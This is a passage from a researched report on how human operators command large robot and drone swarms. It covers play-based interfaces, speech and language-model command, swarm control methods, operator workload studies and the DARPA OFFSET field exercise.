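IMPACT's designers also let operators steer a vehicle manually or build a play from scratch. The RoboFlag results support this decision, since people did better when they had manual control as well as plays. But operators who rely on plays may not stay good at manual control, so their unit also has to practise without plays. In RoboFlag, the extra options stopped helping when there were eight robots, so they may not help much in an emergency with 12 vehicles either.

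An operator may not need to take over the steering when a plan no longer fits. In a simulated mission to search for, track and destroy targets, people who guided an automatic planner through a goal-based interface improved the system's performance by up to 50 per cent, but they made no significant difference to tasks that required fast, precise calculation. At the warehouse, the operator might do best to change the goal, for example to keeping one entrance in view for the firefighters, and let the planner find new routes.

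For that, the operator needs a way to express a goal that isn't on the menu. If nobody has written the play, expert programmers may have to turn the plan into instructions for the machines, which can take minutes or hours. An interface that accepted ordinary language might let the operator give the machines such a goal directly.

### Spoken orders and language models

IMPACT already accepted spoken orders. Operators pressed a pedal and said, for example, "air surveillance" and "at the flight line". The designers expanded the vocabulary from 84 words to 322 for the main experiment, and the system could in principle handle tens of millions of phrases. But operators used speech for only three of the 388 play calls, and touch for none. They did nearly everything with the mouse, most often through the menu on the map.

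Unreliable speech recognition probably explains much of this. The system got about 23 per cent of words wrong even when operators kept to the phrases it was designed for, and 34 per cent across everything they said. If each word had an independent 23 per cent chance of error, the system would get only about a quarter of five-word orders entirely right. Errors tend to cluster, so the true share may be higher, but a mouse click almost always worked. Several operators also complained that the system restricted how they could phrase an order.

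Operators called few plays by voice, but two of them did not confirm a spoken call straight away, so the order stayed open on the screen while they called other plays. These calls took more than 14 minutes on average to complete. In the warehouse example, the operator might think that a drone was on its way when the order still needed approval. Requiring confirmation prevents some mistakes, but an operator who forgets to confirm may leave an urgent task undone.

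Speech was more useful for questions. Operators used it to get most of the information they needed to answer the commander, such as which vehicle could reach the flight line fastest. If the system misunderstood a question, no vehicle moved and they could ask again. Calhoun and colleagues also cite an earlier flight demonstration in which operators reacted to events significantly faster when they called plays by voice, because they could skip cumbersome menus. Whether speech helps therefore depends on how well the recognition works and how good the alternative is, and IMPACT's operators had a quick menu and a hand free to use it.

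Large language models can handle phrasing that designers didn't anticipate, which removes one of the restrictions that IMPACT's operators disliked. They may also understand an order for which nobody has written a play, but the plan they produce for it could be a bad one. Research on planning cited in *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) found that language models are often unreliable planners on their own when a plan has to be correct, and that they are most effective when something outside the model checks their plans.

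GURU, a system from the US company MSBAI, follows this principle. It uses language models to translate what a person wants into a formal internal language and to help people review evidence, but not to make decisions with serious consequences. Specialised learned models then propose actions. A rules engine checks each important action against fixed limits and can block it, and established physics or collision-avoidance software must confirm it. A person sets the goals and constraints, approves the important actions and can override the system. Grosvenor and colleagues contrast this with common arrangements in which a language model plans, acts and checks its own work, or a second model with similar blind spots checks it.

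In the warehouse example, such a system might turn "have a look behind the warehouse, but stay away from the fuel tanks" into a search area, a camera and a forbidden zone. If a proposed route crossed the zone, the rules engine would reject it before the drone moved. This is safer than telling the model to be careful, because the check doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

GURU has coordinated teams of 200 aircraft in simulation, but this does not show that one person can supervise 200 aircraft. Grosvenor and colleagues regard their work on aerodynamics and on objects in orbit as their strongest evidence, and present the aircraft teams mainly as a test of whether the design transfers to another field. When GURU operated ParaView, a program for visualising scientific data, using a store of organised knowledge and specialised training raised its success rate from 55 to 75 per cent. It still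 failed a quarter of the time at a task with no wind, enemy or radio gaps. That failure rate doesn't carry over directly to vehicles, but it shows why the checks matter.

Companies already offer this kind of control. Independent Robotics, which makes underwater robots, advertises a console where operators say what they want and software turns it into a mission with checkpoints. This is a product description, so it provides little evidence of how often operators get the mission they meant.

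A rules engine can't catch every misunderstanding. Suppose the operator means the north warehouse and the model selects the south one. The route is legal, the drone has enough battery and the camera is suitable, so the plan passes every check. Only the operator can notice the mistake, and automation bias makes this less likely when the plan looks tidy and other tasks are waiting. The interface could help by highlighting the chosen building on the map and repeating the order in plain words before asking for approval. Researchers could test this by inserting wrong translations into a mission and counting how many operators approve them as the number of vehicles grows.

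## Commanding a swarm as a whole: experiments with simulated swarms

Each robot in a swarm reacts to its neighbours, so the swarm needs no central planner, unlike a team that carries out plays. The operator can give the same order to 20 robots or to 200.

### How effort grows with the number of robots

Michael Lewis of the University of Pittsburgh classifies control tasks by how fast the operator's effort grows with the size of the team. The idea comes from computer science, where programmers judge an algorithm by how much longer it takes on a larger problem. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe three cases:

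- Effort is constant, written O(1), when the operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves.
- Effort is proportional to the number of robots, written O(n), when the operator deals with each robot separately, for example to approve its target.
- Effort grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>n), when the robots depend on each other and the operator has to coordinate them. If two robots push a box and one gets ahead, the operator has to use the other to straighten the box, and then the first needs attention again.

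Suppose each order takes 20 seconds. In the first case, the operator needs 20 seconds for any number of robots. In the second, 10 robots take 200 seconds and 20 take 400. In the third, the operator might have to adjust the robots in every pair to each other. Ten robots make 45 pairs, which take 15 minutes, and 20 robots make 190 pairs, which take over an hour.

Fan-out applies when each additional robot adds to the operator's work. A swarm's size doesn't affect the operator's workload as long as all its robots work on the same thing. In their survey *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Walker and colleagues (2015) expect that complex missions will force operators to divide their swarms. An operator who splits 100 robots into four independent groups has about as much to do as someone with four robots, and fan-out then applies to the groups. If the groups get in each other's way,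 the operator's effort grows faster than the number of groups.

Keeping the operator's effort constant also limits what the operator can ask for. Sycara and Lewis point out that designers usually fix a swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes it hard to change during a mission. The operator can easily move the whole swarm to a new place, but may have no command for an unusual request.

### Four ways to command a swarm

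Many swarms follow rules like those Craig Reynolds devised in 1987 to animate flocks of birds. Each robot keeps its distance from close neighbours, matches their direction and moves towards the middle of the group around it. No robot has a plan for the whole swarm. In their survey, Kolling and colleagues distinguish four ways an operator can influence such a group.

The operator sees the robots on a map and picks a behaviour from a menu, such as gathering or spreading out. The robots then switch to the matching rule. To spread out, for example, each robot finds the area that is closer to it than to any other robot and moves to the middle of that area. Repeating this step gives good coverage in open terrain, but obstacles can reduce it.

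Control can fail because the operator picks the wrong behaviour. In one experiment in the survey, people tried to cover as much as possible of an area with obstacles by telling a scattered swarm either to gather or to spread out. At first they chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. Over 50 trials they improved to 80 per cent, which shows that people can learn to predict a swarm, though they still chose wrongly one time in five.

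**Changing a parameter.** The robots keep the same rules, but the operator changes a number in them, such as the preferred distance between neighbours. *Fluidic Body* (Eguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) lets a person do this with hand movements. A camera tracks the hand above a table of small robots, and software treats each robot as a particle in a simulated fluid. The hand's outline marks the area for the robots to fill, and the hand's height sets how far apart they stand. Closing the hand makes the fluid more viscous, so each robot matches its neighbours' speed and direction more closely, and the swarm moves as a block that can push an object. When the hand is open, the swarm flows around obstacles.

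Seventeen people tried this in virtual reality on a task that involved avoiding obstacles and pushing an object. They finished faster and more reliably than with a swarm that always behaved the same way, and reported a lower workload. Control fails if the setting does not suit the task, because a soft swarm cannot push well and a stiff one cannot slip through a narrow gap. The comparison with a fluid helps because people know how fluids behave, and the participants could also watch the robots directly. An operator adjusting a number called "attraction" for a distant swarm would find the effect much harder to predict.

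An operator can steer a swarm by controlling one or a few robots, called leaders, and watching how the rest respond. The other robots may recognise a leader and copy its direction, or treat it as an ordinary neighbour and include its direction in an average. If a robot averages its direction with those of four neighbours, and one of them is a leader that has turned by 90 degrees, the robot at first turns by only about 18 degrees. Experiments in the survey found that people had better control with recognisable leaders, although unrecognised leaders worked better when the robots' sensors made large errors. A leader of either kind can leave the swarm behind if it moves too fast. Continuous steering requires a radio link with little delay.

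A leader can push a group as well as pull it. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (Yadav, Jörg and Jain, 2026), 24 people used a simulated robot like a sheepdog to drive 25 simulated animals into a pen. The method is meant for groups that nobody can program, such as birds near a runway. Participants penned an average of 10 animals in 90 seconds when they steered the robot with a joystick, and 20 when they gave it commands such as "flank left" or "drive" and it worked out its own path around the flock. Workload fell from 11.9 with the joystick to 9.7 with commands, on a 21-point scale. Even so, 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and one said they liked being in control of the robot at all times. Looser flocks sometimes split, which left one robot with two groups to herd.

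**Placing attractors or beacons.** The operator places beacons on a map, which can attract nearby robots, repel them or make them adopt any other behaviour. Each robot checks which beacons cover its position and obeys the nearest. The operator doesn't need to know where the robots are, and one beacon can guide every robot that passes an obstacle without a new command each time. But until someone removes it, the beacon also affects robots that the operator wanted for something else.

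### Selecting robots or placing beacons

In 2013, Kolling, Sycara and colleagues compared two of these methods in *Human-Swarm Interaction*. Thirty-two people, mostly students, used simulated swarms to collect information from people who appeared at random places on a map. The information lost value while no robot was nearby, and the robots had to stay in radio contact with a base to deliver it. Some participants drew a box around a group of robots and chose a behaviour for it, while the others placed beacons. The same seven behaviours were available with both methods. After 25 minutes of training, each participant completed seven five-minute missions.

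With 100 robots, people who selected groups scored 779 points on average and people who used beacons scored 627. A command to a selected group changed the behaviour of 10 robots on average, while a beacon command changed that of 30. Participants whose beacon commands affected more robots tended to score lower (correlation −0.45). Many of the robots that a beacon affected were probably more useful where they had been.

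The researchers also varied the number of robots on two maps with obstacles. They gave robots in larger swarms shorter ranges and weaker sensors, so that every swarm had about the same overall ability. The table shows the share of all available information that each method collected. In the autonomous swarm, robots wandered at random and stopped when they found something.

| Robots | Selecting groups | Beacons | Autonomous swarm |
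|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 37.0% | 39.2% | 35.9% |
| 100 | 35.5% | 30.4% | 35.0% |
| 150 | 28.1% | 25.5% | 33.4% |
| 200 | 31.2% | 27.1% | 35.4% |

The autonomous swarm did about equally well at every size, so the decline in the other two columns came from the difficulty of commanding more robots. As the swarm grew, people made each command affect more robots instead of giving more commands, so their control became less precise. Command effort stayed constant, as Lewis's scheme predicts, even though performance declined.

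Among people who selected groups, those who gave more commands tended to score higher in the largest swarm. The correlation was 0.79 with 200 robots and 0.11 with 50. More skilled people may have worked faster, or effort beyond the constant minimum may improve scores in large swarms. Beacon users showed no such correlation. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020) cites earlier research in which beacons became more advantageous in larger swarms because they needed less influence from the operator. In this experiment, people did give fewer commands with beacons, but their scores fell faster as the swarm grew than the scores of people who selected groups.

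Human operators did no better than the simplest automation. In an open area, robots that wandered at random collected 64 per cent of the information, compared with 49 per cent for people who selected groups and 38 per cent for people who used beacons. On maps with obstacles, people did about as well as the random swarm, because the obstacles sharply reduced its performance and reduced theirs less. The best algorithms designed for the task beat people on every map. But their designers knew the task in advance, and a real operator is most useful when the mission differs from what the designers expected.

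### Waiting before the next command

Leaving a swarm alone can help, partly because a command disturbs it. The robots need time to settle on a new direction or reach a new formation, and a second command before then can disturb them again. Researchers at Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon named this effect neglect benevolence. Unlike neglect tolerance, which only limits how long the operator can stay away, neglect benevolence is a reason to stay away, because the swarm may improve at first when left alone.

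In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (2012), Walker, Nunnally, Lewis, Sycara and colleagues studied the effect with 40 simulated robots. Each robot could sense neighbours within 4 metres. When the operator gave a direction, each robot's reading of it was off by a different amount, so at first they set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot then changed its direction to the average of its own and its neighbours' directions, until connected robots moved the same way.

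Robots can move out of each other's sensing range before they agree on a direction. Two robots that start 3 metres apart and each move at half a metre per second, in directions 60 degrees apart, can separate at that same speed. After two seconds they are 4 metres apart, at the limit of their sensing range. Beyond it, neither includes the other in its average, and they may continue in different directions. Each new command makes every robot misjudge its direction again, so a quick series of commands can split the swarm. Operators could counter this with a different command, which made robots move apart if they were too close and together if they were too far apart. But if they gave it too early, these movements interfered with the agreement on direction.

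Twenty-one people each completed three missions, in random order, in an area 100 metres square with 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the swarm together mattered. One mission had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots, and the robots' positions took another 10 seconds to reach the operator. The third had the same delays, but the display predicted where each robot would be. The researchers used a number to measure how well connected the swarm was. It is zero if the swarm has split and rises as more links hold the swarm together.

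| Mission | Commands | Connectedness | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With a delay, operators waited to see what a command had done before giving another, and the swarm was better connected. This supports the idea that frequent commands weaken a swarm, but it does not show that waiting improves results, because operators found the most targets without a delay, when they gave the most commands. The delay itself made the task harder, which may have hidden a benefit from waiting. With the predictive display, operators found almost as many targets as without a delay while giving about a third fewer commands.

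*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) reports a trade-off. Operators who often told the robots to adjust their spacing covered more ground than those who did so less often, but their swarms strayed further from the ordered direction. Both groups found similar numbers of targets, and the paper calls the two approaches equally successful. The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes the result more strongly, as evidence that operators who gave frequent commands performed worse.

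Later work made a clearer case for waiting by measuring how soon a swarm reaches a new goal. In *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) proved that for some swarms whose movements follow linear equations, an operator can get the swarm to a second goal sooner by delaying the second command. They also developed an algorithm to calculate the best time to send it.

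A single robot illustrates how this is possible. Suppose its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the remaining distance in metres, so it slows down as it approaches its assigned place. It is heading for a place 10 metres ahead when the operator decides it should stop after 5 metres instead. If the operator changes the order at once, the robot takes about 39 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the new place. If the operator waits 7 seconds, the robot is already passing the 5-metre mark, and the new order stops it there. In a swarm, the new places do not all lie on the robots' current paths, so the best moment to change the order is a compromise, and for some pairs of goals it is best to change it immediately.

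Operators can't easily see when a swarm is ready for its next order. In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015), people watched a swarm form one shape and chose when to order it into another. With practice, they came close to the best time, and displays that showed the robots' progress towards agreement could improve their timing. This suggests that software could show operators when a swarm has settled enough for the next order. Calculating that time requires information about the second goal and how the robots move, so wind or a lost radio link could make the software's advice wrong. If the swarm is heading towards people, the operator has to stop it immediately, however badly that disturbs its formation.

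If an operator has several groups and one needs 30 seconds to settle, the operator can also use that time to command another without harming the first.

### Watching a swarm that changes size

Commanding 20 drones can take the same effort as commanding 10, but watching 20 takes more. The number of drones may also change during a mission, because some run out of battery, break down or join late. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect workload in two studies with 34 people in total, reported in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*.

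Participants watched 7-second clips in which simulated drones in four colours flew across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. Afterwards, participants reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw swarms of 8 to 24, and the number changed by up to 16.

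The researchers compared each workload rating with ratings for swarms of the same size that had not changed since the previous clip. Workload was usually the same or higher after a small decrease in swarm size, and the same or lower after a small increase. For example, ten drones could feel more demanding after a clip with 12 than after another clip with 10. The pattern also appeared in the second study for changes of four drones, though less clearly for decreases. Small changes had little effect on how often people named the right colour.

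When the swarm size changed by eight or more drones, the effects on workload faded and then disappeared, but accuracy began to fall after increases and rise after decreases. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that larger changes would move workload further from its usual level for that swarm size. They interpret the opposite result as a mental reset, in which a shock makes people abandon their previous approach and start again. Several participants did describe large increases as stressful.

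The effects of small changes were modest, and the way people use rating scales could also explain them. Someone who has just rated a clip 5 may give the next one a 5 too unless it feels clearly different. That rating would be too high after a small decrease and too low after a small increase. After a large change, the person would choose a new number. Hunt and colleagues can't separate this habit from a real after-effect of earlier work, because they measured workload only by ratings.

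The researchers suggest adding drones in small steps and making larger changes where a reset might help. Their experiment is only weak evidence for doing this in a real operation. Participants watched the swarm but never commanded it, and software can often report a missing drone. A real operator would also have to decide whether to send a replacement, close the gap or call off the mission, and might find a small loss harder to deal with than it appears in the clips.

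### What a summary of the swarm can show

Nobody can follow 100 robots individually for long, so a display has to summarise them. The survey by Kolling and colleagues describes an experiment on how little information operators need to direct a swarm that searches for targets. In one version, operators received the position of one robot at a time. In another, the swarm calculated its centre and average direction and sent only those. In the third, every robot sent its position. Operators performed about as well with the summary as with all the positions, so a few numbers may be enough to move a swarm as a whole.

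Swarms with very different shapes can have the same centre and spread. Suppose a display shows the centre of 40 robots and their spread, calculated as the root mean square distance from the centre. If the swarm has split into two tight groups of 20 that are 100 metres apart, the centre lies on empty ground between them and the spread is 50 metres. A ring of robots with a radius of 50 metres around the same point has the same centre and spread. The spread is also 50 metres if 39 robots are close together and one has strayed 320 metres away, although the centre is then only 8 metres from the main group. The operator can send the swarm north in all three cases, but can't tell from the centre and spread whether it has split.

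In Yadav and colleagues' herding software, a single stray animal could distort the calculated centre of the flock, so they made the software ignore groups of fewer than three. This helps the robot stay behind the main flock, but a display that did the same would hide any one or two members that had strayed. For an operator responsible for armed drones, one stray drone may matter more than the position of the other 39.

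A summary can also be out of date. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, robots could travel 5 metres, further than they could sense each other, in the 10 seconds before their positions reached the operator. A swarm that looked connected on the screen might therefore already have split. The predictive display extended each robot's current path in a straight line, which restored much of the lost performance. But it did not calculate how the robots would influence each other, so it could not reliably show whether they were about to separate.

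Even an accurate, current summary may not show why a swarm's behavior has changed. A growing spread could mean that the robots are avoiding an obstacle, responding to a bad command or losing radio contact. Hunt and colleagues note that summaries such as heat maps can reduce workload, but that operators often still need to see individual robots to diagnose faults.

A summary of the swarm may leave out the robots that most need help. In the beacon experiment by Kolling and colleagues, robots that lost contact with the base disappeared from the operator's map and wandered about. Averages calculated from the remaining robots can look normal even when part of the swarm is lost, so the operator may not notice the loss unless the display also shows how many robots have stopped reporting and where each was last seen.

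## One commander and about 100 robots: the final OFFSET field exercise

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA, sent large groups of real robots into mock towns. This brought practical problems that the simulated swarm experiments avoided, such as changing batteries and launching aircraft from a crowded car park. DARPA wanted small infantry units to use up to 250 aerial and ground robots in a city. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) describes the last exercise, held at the US Army's Fort Campbell in November 2021. Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN each led a team that had built a complete system. Before the exercise, Janes reported that both teams would try to have a single operator control more than 200 vehicles.

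Raytheon BBN's team, which included Oregon State University and the software company SIFT, called its system CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). The team measured the workload of its operators, whom the programme called swarm commanders. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer with a plain yes.

### From a plan to a route

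*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the CCAST team had planned to bring 250 vehicles but ended up with 183. These were 44 ground robots and 139 small drones, all commercial models that cost between about $750 and $3,900. The robots had to search the town for information, find an important target and secure it. DARPA marked everything they had to find with AprilTags, which are printed square codes that a simple camera can read. Some tags stood for armed enemies or bombs and had a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a nearby robot, which put it out of the mission until a medic revived it.

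An order passed through three stages:

1. The commander started a tactic, a ready-made order much like a play. Before each mission, the team combined many tactics into a mission plan with several phases, and the commander started them by pressing virtual buttons. The commander could also issue individual tactics at any time.
2. A central program, the dispatcher, picked the vehicles. It looked for free ones nearby with enough battery and the right equipment. To search a building, it sent four drones with forward-facing cameras to look at the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera to look at the roof.
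3. Each vehicle planned its own route, using a method that tries out random branches until one reaches the goal. A drone climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres, flew over the rooftops and came down to within a few metres of the ground to read the tags. Then it flew back to its own spot in the launch area.

The vehicles sent their positions and what they found to the dispatcher over a mobile phone network, and the dispatcher relayed this to the commander and the other vehicles.

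The CCAST team called any group of vehicles that shared a task a "swarm". The vehicles avoided each other, but a central program divided the work among them. CCAST therefore resembled several teams carrying out plays more than a swarm whose members coordinate among themselves. The system also depended heavily on its network. When the network needed a restart, the team also had to restart the dispatcher and every vehicle.

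### Standing over a virtual town

Walker, Hamell and colleagues (2023) describe the commander's interface in *Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)*. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and stood over a three-dimensional model of the town, using the left-hand controller to move, turn or enlarge the model and the right-hand controller to point at things and open menus. Vehicles on the same task had the same colour. Pointing at a vehicle brought up a symbol showing its battery level, radio contact, equipment and current task. Panels on either side listed the tactics in progress and the known threats.

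The commander could issue a tactic in three ways:

- Choose the tactic and every vehicle from a menu. This gave the most control but took the longest.
- Point at a building or vehicle, so that the menu filled in part of the order, then check or change the rest and confirm it.
- Point and start the tactic immediately, leaving the details to default settings and the dispatcher. Two clicks were enough to send five drones to search a building.

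With about 100 robots, the commander had to rely mostly on the quick methods. The drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on one battery. If 75 drones each need a new task every 15 minutes, a commander who tasks them one by one has to give an order every 12 seconds. With five drones per order, one order a minute is enough. The commanders issued an average of 147 tactics per shift at Fort Campbell, compared with 33 at the previous exercise. Walker and colleagues attribute the faster tasking to improved menus and a better display of the mission plan.

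The team dropped spoken orders because speech recognition kept failing in the field, as it had in the IMPACT experiment. The team had also tried live video in earlier exercises, but the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact. The robots recognised the tags and the software placed matching icons on the virtual table, so the commanders did not have to interpret dozens of camera pictures.

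### Measuring the commanders' workload

The two commanders had been developing the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. Commander 1 had run every field exercise, while Commander 2 had attended only one before. They took turns leading shifts of one to three and a half hours. The team completed 20 shifts and collected workload data in 12. Four of these were held in a hotel conference room because of rain, with only virtual vehicles. The other eight took place in the mock town, most with both real and virtual vehicles.

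A chest strap recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Neural networks turned these signals into estimates of mental, physical, speech and listening workload. Every five seconds, the software combined these estimates with a value for visual workload into an overall score from 0 to 100, where 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload. Adams and colleagues also asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue about every ten minutes.

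The team never measured visual workload, because its eye tracker did not fit under the headset, so it used an average from a computer model of a person supervising a single aircraft. This is a serious gap, since the commander's job consisted largely of looking, and it could have hidden moments of overload. For example, if the overall figure is a simple average of the five kinds of workload, and the four measured kinds are at 55 while visual workload is really at 90, the average is 62, which is overload. With a fixed value of 50 for visual workload, the average is 54, which is normal.

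Other errors may have pushed the figure up. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, and the software counted part of that rise as physical work. At one point it put Commander 2's physical workload at 63, although this commander was not moving enough to explain it. The noise meter also failed in every shift, so the team replaced most of its readings with random values similar to the good ones. The estimates can show when workload rose and fell, but they are too rough to justify much confidence in the exact share above 60.

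### Overload did not follow the number of vehicles

Of the 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in overload, or about 3.1 per cent. (The paper gives 3.2 per cent, apparently because it divides by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) At one estimate every five seconds, that is about half an hour of overload in 17 hours. Overload occurred in 8 of the 12 shifts, and there was no underload.

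The table shows eight of the shifts and the number of vehicles announced before each. The shares of overload are calculated from the counts Adams and colleagues report.

| Shift | Commander | Physical vehicles | Virtual vehicles | Share in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 13:00 | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11 November, 15:00 | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
| 12 November, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
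| 13 November, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | Both (1 measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

The highest share of overload came from a hotel room with 26 virtual vehicles, and the shift with the most vehicles had no measured overload. This is roughly what we would expect if the commander's effort depends on the number of orders and problems rather than the number of robots. But the shifts also differed in their missions, faults, weather and commanders, and speech data was missing for 11 November. The exercise was not designed to isolate the effect of fleet size, so it can't show that adding robots leaves the commander's workload unchanged.

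The overall share of time in overload understates how common overload was during busy periods, because time the commander spent waiting counts as normal workload. On the afternoon of 18 November, Commander 1's estimated workload was 52 at 14:10, when the team was trying to find out why drones had not taken off. Ten minutes later, while Commander 1 waited for the next launch, it was 36.

### The shift on 16 November

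On 16 November, DARPA brought important visitors to watch. The team wanted to launch every working vehicle at once and keep as many as possible moving for the first half hour. The launch area held 91 physical vehicles: 81 drones and 10 ground robots. Commander 2 was in charge and rated their stress at 7, the maximum, about 15 minutes before the start.

At 10:00, Commander 2 started the mission plan, which sent out the first wave with eight tactics. Many vehicles immediately blocked each other. Commanders usually waited for blocked vehicles to find a new route, but the visitors were watching, so Commander 2 began to intervene early. One remedy was an order called Nudge, which made a drone climb a little and plan again. Commander 2's workload reached the overload range within the first five minutes.

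It peaked at 70 at 10:07, when Commander 2 was trying to work out which drones were still stuck over the launch area. Others were already coming back, and it was unclear whether they had finished their tasks or had been neutralised. At around 10:15, a team member walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive the neutralised drones, and the crew changed their batteries. Meanwhile, Commander 2 prepared the next orders and issued 14 of them within about a minute.

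From 10:20, larger groups took off and more vehicles blocked each other. Overload lasted more than two minutes without a break. Just before 10:35, Commander 2 issued a tactic meant for nearly 60 vehicles. By then, the team had used 74 of the 91 physical vehicles, many more than once. In this first part of the shift, 70 of 432 workload estimates (16 per cent) were in overload.

After most of the visitors had left, the team added 30 virtual vehicles, and the share of overload fell to 5 per cent. But the longest overload of the shift came during this calmer period, when Commander 2 spent 3 minutes and 35 seconds from 10:43 trying to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. As in the MIT experiments, much of the difficulty was knowing which vehicles needed help. Later the commander mostly sent out smaller groups, such as seven drones or one to four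 ground robots.

Some of the early interventions may have been unnecessary. Brown and Adams found that 241 blockages in the first hour lasted a minute or less, and 195 of these lasted less than 30 seconds. When they ran the same plan 20 times in simulation without the commander's extra orders, most blockages again cleared within 30 seconds. This resembles neglect benevolence, because an operator who waits half a minute might find that most blockages have cleared without help. However, the simulation had no enemies to neutralise the drones, and the commander may have used Nudge mainly for the few blockages that would otherwise have lasted.

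The team could also have prevented some of the congestion. Satellite positions could be off by up to 5 metres, so the team tried to keep the vehicles 5 metres apart on the ground. Before the exercise, Brown and Adams had calculated that 240 vehicles would not fit into the launch area at that distance. In their simulations, launching the drones in two or three waves usually reduced congestion, but too many waves could increase it. The team instead launched as many vehicles as it could at once for the visitors.

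### What drove workload up

Starting a mission plan took little effort, but Commander 1 described it as a moment of great anxiety because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. Both commanders found it much harder to pick vehicles by hand. They did this because the dispatcher could not detect some hardware faults and might reselect a robot that a commander had seen behaving oddly. It also mixed real and virtual vehicles in the same task. In one shift, Commander 1 had to pick out only virtual drones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety staff standing near the real ones. Commander 1 recalled feeling "red lined" when such work continued without a break.

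In Lewis's scheme for control tasks, a search order takes the same effort for any number of vehicles if the dispatcher picks them, but the effort grows with the number if the commander has to pick them. If finding and checking one drone takes 5 seconds, choosing five for a building takes 25 seconds, and choosing 50 for ten buildings takes more than four minutes. By then, the first drones may already be returning.

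Lost radio contact made all of this harder. Vehicles needed a clear line of sight to the network's antenna, and buildings often blocked it. At times the positions shown on the virtual table were half a minute old or more, and Commander 1 compared giving orders then to "flying blind". The commander also had to judge whether a motionless robot had crashed, broken down or only lost its connection.

The longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, happened on 17 November while the team was trying to get its system to work. Repeated network failures had kept nearly all the physical vehicles on the ground, so the team restarted with 30 virtual ones, and Commander 2 struggled to get orders through. Later in the same shift, the team launched real drones in strong wind. Some soon fell, and colleagues urged Commander 2 to recall the other drones of that model. Commander 2 could not do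 this at first because the interface was not receiving their positions.

Talking with colleagues also added to the commanders' workload. One commander mentioned a colleague who switched rapidly between asking for information and asking for new orders. To answer, the commander had to turn away from the virtual town and then work out where they had left off, much as operators do when they switch between vehicles.

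Some tasks also required more precision than the robots could provide. To deal with a tag, the commander might have to place a waypoint within about 60 centimetres of the correct spot, but satellite positions could be off by several metres. Some tags required several robots to be close enough at the same time.

For these reasons, missions often began with large groups and ended with the commander directing single robots. Walker and colleagues conclude that different ideas apply at each stage. Early on, when many drones are searching buildings, the commander has to avoid disturbing them too soon. Later, it matters how long each robot can manage alone, as in the fan-out equation. A commander who can launch 100 robots may therefore be able to supervise far fewer an hour later.

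### How many robots there were

Descriptions of the exercise give very different numbers, partly because they count different things:

- On 16 November, the team had 91 physical vehicles available and used 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The total for the shift was 103 vehicles, but this includes virtual ones.
- Walker and colleagues report up to 226 vehicles under a single commander. The team owned only 183 physical vehicles, so this number must include others, such as virtual ones.
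- C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* gives 130 physical and 30 simulated drones under one operator of Raytheon's system.
- Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* refers to up to 250 vehicles deployed simultaneously, which is possible only if virtual ones count.

Adams and colleagues list only one shift with at least 130 physical vehicles, the afternoon of 18 November, and it had two commanders. One took the west of the town and the other the east. The team had 140 physical and 50 virtual vehicles and used 110 of the 190. Commander 1, whose workload stayed normal, felt that sharing the job made it easier. Commander 2 launched the mission plan and felt a higher workload, partly because of the need to coordinate, but the team collected no workload data from Commander 2 in that shift. The absence of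 overload in the table is therefore weak evidence of how a single commander would have coped.

The largest physical fleet in the listed shifts with one commander was 93 vehicles, excluding the 118 on 17 November that hardly left the ground. Fewer than 93 were working at any one time, because drones kept returning with empty batteries or after an enemy tag had neutralised them. The virtual vehicles were also easier to run, because they always carried out their orders, could not block each other, and nobody had to stand near them. The commander's main difficulty with them was telling them apart from real ones.

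Even so, launching and redirecting 74 real robots in 35 minutes is remarkable for one person. The evidence that one person can command 100 is weaker, because it relies on virtual vehicles, a second commander, or counts that include available vehicles that were not in use.

### Who did the rest of the work

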